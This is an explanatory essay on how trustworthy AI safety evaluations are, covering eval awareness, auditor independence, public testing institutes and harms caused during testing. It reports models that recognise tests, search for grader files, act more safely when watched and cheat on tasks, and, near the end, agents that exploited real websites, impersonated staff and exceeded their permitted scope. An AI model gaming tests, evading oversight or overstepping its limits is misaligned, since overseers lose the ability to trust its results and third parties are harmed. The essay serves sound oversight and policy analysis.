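A model can recognise a test even if every question in it is new. For example, the prompt may name a company that doesn't exist, or the task may look too tidy. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py" and reason about what would satisfy the grader. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed awareness of being tested in 1–2% of cases, compared with 20.6% for an experimental model.

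Evaluators have found that models from several companies can recognise tests. Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

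The measured rate sometimes falls. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. But these figures are based on what a model writes, so a lower one could mean that the model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as sometimes aware of being tested without showing it.

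Whether a model recognises a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. This suggests that tests make models look safer than they are.

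OpenAI found the opposite in another setting. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was for.

Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference to their scores. Telling them the test's correct objective raised scores substantially, and telling them a false one lowered scores. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* (Brinsa, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.1 Sol, which succeeded 92% of the time when the prompt said the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% when it said the test was about prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious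 instructions in material an AI system reads. A plausible explanation is that a model watching for fake instructions will treat a genuine warning as one of them and ignore it.

Simply telling a model that it is being tested may make it cheat less, at least for one newer model. In a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice tried only this one change to the prompt, in a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and calls the work very tentative.

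### What this means for a safety grade

Suppose a chatbot recognises AILuminate's prompts about weapons as a test and gives unsafe answers to 10% of them, but would give unsafe answers to 40% of the same requests from real users. The reference rate is 24.4%, so the chatbot's rate on the test is 0.41 times the reference, which earns a Very Good. Its rate in real use would be 1.64 times the reference, which would earn a Fair. Adding more prompts of the same kind would make the grade look more precise without correcting it. Comparing the chatbot with a reference model doesn't fix this either, unless the reference model recognises the test as often and reacts in the same way.

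A buyer can't correct for this by assuming that every grade is too generous, because OpenAI's six models did worse in tests than in actual use. Publishers could help by running part of each test with different statements of its purpose and printing the range of scores. A buyer who saw a range of 18% to 92% would know not to rely on any single number within it. An old grade is also little help in judging a new model, even if the questions are the same, because the new model may be better at recognising them.

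The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations, removes details that identify the users and has a new model continue them. The model then identifies a conversation as a possible test about as often as it does in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines such simulations with fixed tests, monitoring, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Outside evaluators can't easily run these simulations, because the developer has the conversations. Users may also object if their chats go to another organisation, even with identifying details removed.

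## Public institutes and proposals for checking the evaluators

When an evaluator reports that a product passed, few readers can tell whether the evaluator was careful or lenient. Other industries had this problem long before AI did, and in one of them economists ran an experiment to find out what makes inspectors honest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to get a private audit every year. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work.

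*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the regulator that included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants kept the old system, under which they paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the work should have cost. For the other half, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

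Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and such reports were about 80% less common under the new system. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures. The largest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same year and reported more honestly under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

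The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each one. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce each other. For example, without re-checks, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen.

### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has much more data on this question, though none from an experiment like Gujarat's. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, has compared drug and device studies sponsored by companies with those that weren't. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, an earlier version of the review, which drew on 48 papers, found that company-sponsored studies were more likely to find a product effective, less likely to find harms and more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial. The 2017 update covered 75 papers comparing more than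 8,000 trials, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes its results as the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

The pattern also appears in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

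Sponsors were not assigned to these trials at random. Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias in the research. An AI developer could likewise commission tests in subjects where its model is strong.

The difference persists even though most trial reports list their funders. Disclosure has still been useful, because it let researchers sort thousands of trials by funder and measure it. Nobody could do the same for AI evaluations today, because many don't include who paid for them.

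### What would work for AI

Each part of the Gujarat reform has a possible equivalent in AI.

| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | An outside body assigns the evaluator | Few evaluators are qualified, and some have ties to the developer |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Developers pay into a shared fund | Evaluators also depend on developers for access |
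| Unannounced re-checks | A second evaluator repeats some of the tests | The second evaluator needs the same model and the same access |
| Bonus for accuracy | Higher pay when the two results agree | Both evaluators may use the same faulty test |

The researchers raised the money for Gujarat's central pool, and the plants paid nothing into it. The experiment therefore didn't test a fund that the audited companies pay into, which is what most people propose for AI.

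Re-checks would have to be more frequent in AI. Suppose an audit team in Gujarat audited 15 plants and faked every result. If each plant had a 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that at least one would be re-checked was about 96%. An AI evaluator that carried out two assessments a year would face only a 36% chance at the same rate. Raising that to 96% would require repeating about four out of every five assessments.

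Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that refused an audit, or cut off its water and electricity, but an AI developer usually faces no penalty for refusing to let an evaluator test an unreleased model. Only governments can change that, and several already run their own testing institutes.

### The British and American institutes

The UK and the US both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The UK put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress allowed the American one up to $10 million for 2024. Both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and turned towards crime and national security and away from bias. The American one, which is part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

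According to NIST, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that remain unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Few private evaluators get that kind of access.

Even a public institute can confirm little without a developer's cooperation. Transformer reported that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards on cyberattacks in six hours, but AISI could not then check OpenAI's fixes.

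The two institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026, when the network completed its first best-practice guidance. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to:

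- define what an evaluation is for and choose suitable benchmarks
- keep settings and scoring comparable between evaluations
- get a model to perform at its best
- keep logs and find faults in the test

An evaluator that followed this advice would avoid many of the errors that make the same model score differently when different evaluators test it. But the advice is technical, and an evaluator could follow all of it while getting half its income from the developer whose model it was testing.

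Members also published papers on questions the guidance leaves open. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about their aims and methods, but withhold details such as data on weapons. France's institute advised evaluators who are short of time to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision.

### Political pressure on government testing

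Public institutes answer to politicians, although they don't need developers' fees. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that CAISI had renegotiated earlier testing partnerships to fit the White House's AI plan and directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Politicians also control who runs the institute. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was reportedly about to become CAISI's director in 2026 when the Commerce Department decided against him. The post went to Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. A government can have a good reason to reject someone who recently worked for two of the companies it tests. But staff who see officials drop a candidate so abruptly may hesitate to publish something those officials won't like.

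The testing framework that the White House drew up in summer 2026 is the clearest example of the problem. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a classified process to benchmark models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to fall under the order, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order also asked for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government a model up to 30 days before release.

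Officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies on 4 August, but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Researchers and American allies would have to guess how the policy worked, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Senate Democrats called for a public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the unpublished one.

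There is a good case for hiding the test questions, but it doesn't apply to the procedure. The government could explain, without revealing any questions, who makes the decision, what evidence they consider and how a developer can object.

Secrecy matters more because the framework may not be voluntary in practice. In June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company on security before they returned. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* suggests that the government may enforce the framework as mandatory, given its repeated attempts to restrict models. The newsletter also reports that the framework at first exempted models with downloadable weights, and that the White House was planning to include them once they became capable enough. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller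 AI labs aren't happy*, reported that companies excluded from the discussions could not easily find out which rules would apply to them, and that smaller AI labs complained.

### Graded audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check whole companies instead of single models. The auditors would examine how a developer guards against misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of its models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also look at models the company uses only internally.

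Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

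These labels would help ordinary readers, because "independently evaluated" can currently mean three days with a chat window or eleven weeks inside the company. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example after a major change to the model. Buyers would then be less likely to rely on an outdated audit.

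Many of the proposal's 48 authors stand to gain from it. They include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, as well as Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI promotes and pilots such audits. It refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits for using the models of six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, though people who do evaluations are also the most likely to know what is wrong with them.

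AVERI has tried one way of giving auditors deeper access without leaks. In August 2026 it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate. According to MINT Research, the test ran inside an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, where Google couldn't read the prompts and AVERI couldn't read the model. The computing overhead was under 5%, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

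The protection was incomplete because the parties couldn't inspect all the code, and Google's services helped to verify that the enclave was secure. AVERI gave its findings to Google privately and published no safety score. The pilot is evidence that the method can work on a small model, but buyers learned nothing about Gemini from it.

### Accreditation

A company choosing an evaluator has much the same trouble as a buyer choosing a model. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". He would build an accreditation system before anything else. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says people will always suspect an auditor paid by its client, so someone has to oversee auditors and check that they follow the rules.

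Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Accreditation can keep out people who don't know how to do the work, but it does little about competent people who have a reason to please their clients. Gujarat's auditors were certified, and many still filed false reports. Accreditation could also keep out newcomers if established firms wrote the entry requirements, and the field already has too few evaluators.

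Fathom compares accreditation to the UL mark on a toaster, which tells shoppers that an independent laboratory has tested it for safety. A similar mark for benchmarks would require someone to grade them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, the paper that described the repairs to AILuminate, presents a scoring system for this called BenchRisk. Its developers studied 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 precautions. All 26 had a significant weakness in at least one of five areas, such as correctness or how long the benchmark stays useful.

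BenchRisk scores a benchmark on the precautions its makers took and doesn't count the errors in its answer key. FrontierMath would have earned credit for its expert review despite the errors that Epoch AI later found. A mark for benchmarks would be more convincing if the grader also re-checked a random sample of questions, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings.

### Pooled funding

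The AI proposal closest to the Gujarat reform is Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory fund, in which a separate administrator picks the evaluator. Brundage has raised a similar idea, a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Either would stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator.

Suppose six developers each pay $5 million a year into a fund. If an evaluator writes a harsh report on one of them, that developer can't replace the evaluator or cut its fee the next year. But if the six developers also appoint the fund's administrator, the evaluator has a reason not to offend any of them, much as MLCommons has a reason not to offend its members as a group. If the government appoints the administrator, the evaluator may worry about offending officials instead. A board with fixed terms and members from several kinds of organisation would reduce both risks.

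A fund also can't make a developer cooperate. An evaluator the fund assigns would still need a legal right to see the model.

| Proposal | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Graded audits | Readers can't tell how thorough an evaluation was | The developer may still choose and pay the auditor |
| Accreditation | Clients can't tell who is competent | Competent auditors may still want to please clients |
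| Pooled funding with assigned evaluators | Developers can shop around | Access to models, and influence over the fund |
| Random re-checks | Nobody tests the evaluator's accuracy | The cost, and the need for a second evaluator with access |

### Legal duties and the White House accord

Existing rules mostly require developers to use an outside evaluator but give little guidance on how to choose one. The EU's code of practice, for example, requires developers to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, but it applies only to companies that sign it.

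Laws in California and New York already require developers to have safety policies. Illinois goes further under a law that AVERI endorsed as a bill and Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, the state's largest frontier developers must undergo yearly audits of whether they comply with their own policies, though a vague policy makes such an audit easier to pass.

At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have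 signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

The signatories have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They will apparently choose the auditors before settling the standards those auditors will apply.

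In Illinois and under the accord, the company being audited hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The auditors may do better work than Gujarat's did, because journalists and researchers will examine their reports. But most of the evidence will be confidential, and critics can't spot a false result without the data. Legislators could copy the cheapest part of Gujarat's reform by paying a second evaluator to repeat a random selection of the tests.

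### When an evaluation causes harm

Evaluators can also do damage while they work. In October 2026, AI agents tried to exploit Epoch AI's website during an outside alignment evaluation involving another firm, Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff. The agents didn't get any private data.

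In another case, the evaluator Irregular invented a company name for a cybersecurity test and later discovered that it matched a real web address. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the test environment had internet access and that models tried to break into the real site in a handful of runs. Nolan separately reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet after Irregular misconfigured a test, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another organisation's service.

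Public institutes make such mistakes too. AISI (2026) reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, mostly in one sustained line of activity by a single agent in late July. AISI published these figures itself, which makes it easier for other evaluators to learn from the episode.

Independence standards such as AEF-1 wouldn't have prevented any of this, because an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still leave a network connection open. The risk is also greater when developers hand over models without their usual safeguards. An accreditation body could require evaluators to check invented names against real addresses, block internet access unless a test needs it, and tell anyone affected within a fixed number of days. It could also require insurance, since Fathom notes that the law is almost entirely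 unsettled on who is liable when an AI system that passed an evaluation later causes harm.

A model tested in strict isolation may infer from the lack of internet access that it is in a test, and behave differently. Evaluators who need a realistic setting could keep the connection open and have someone watch each run and stop it if necessary.
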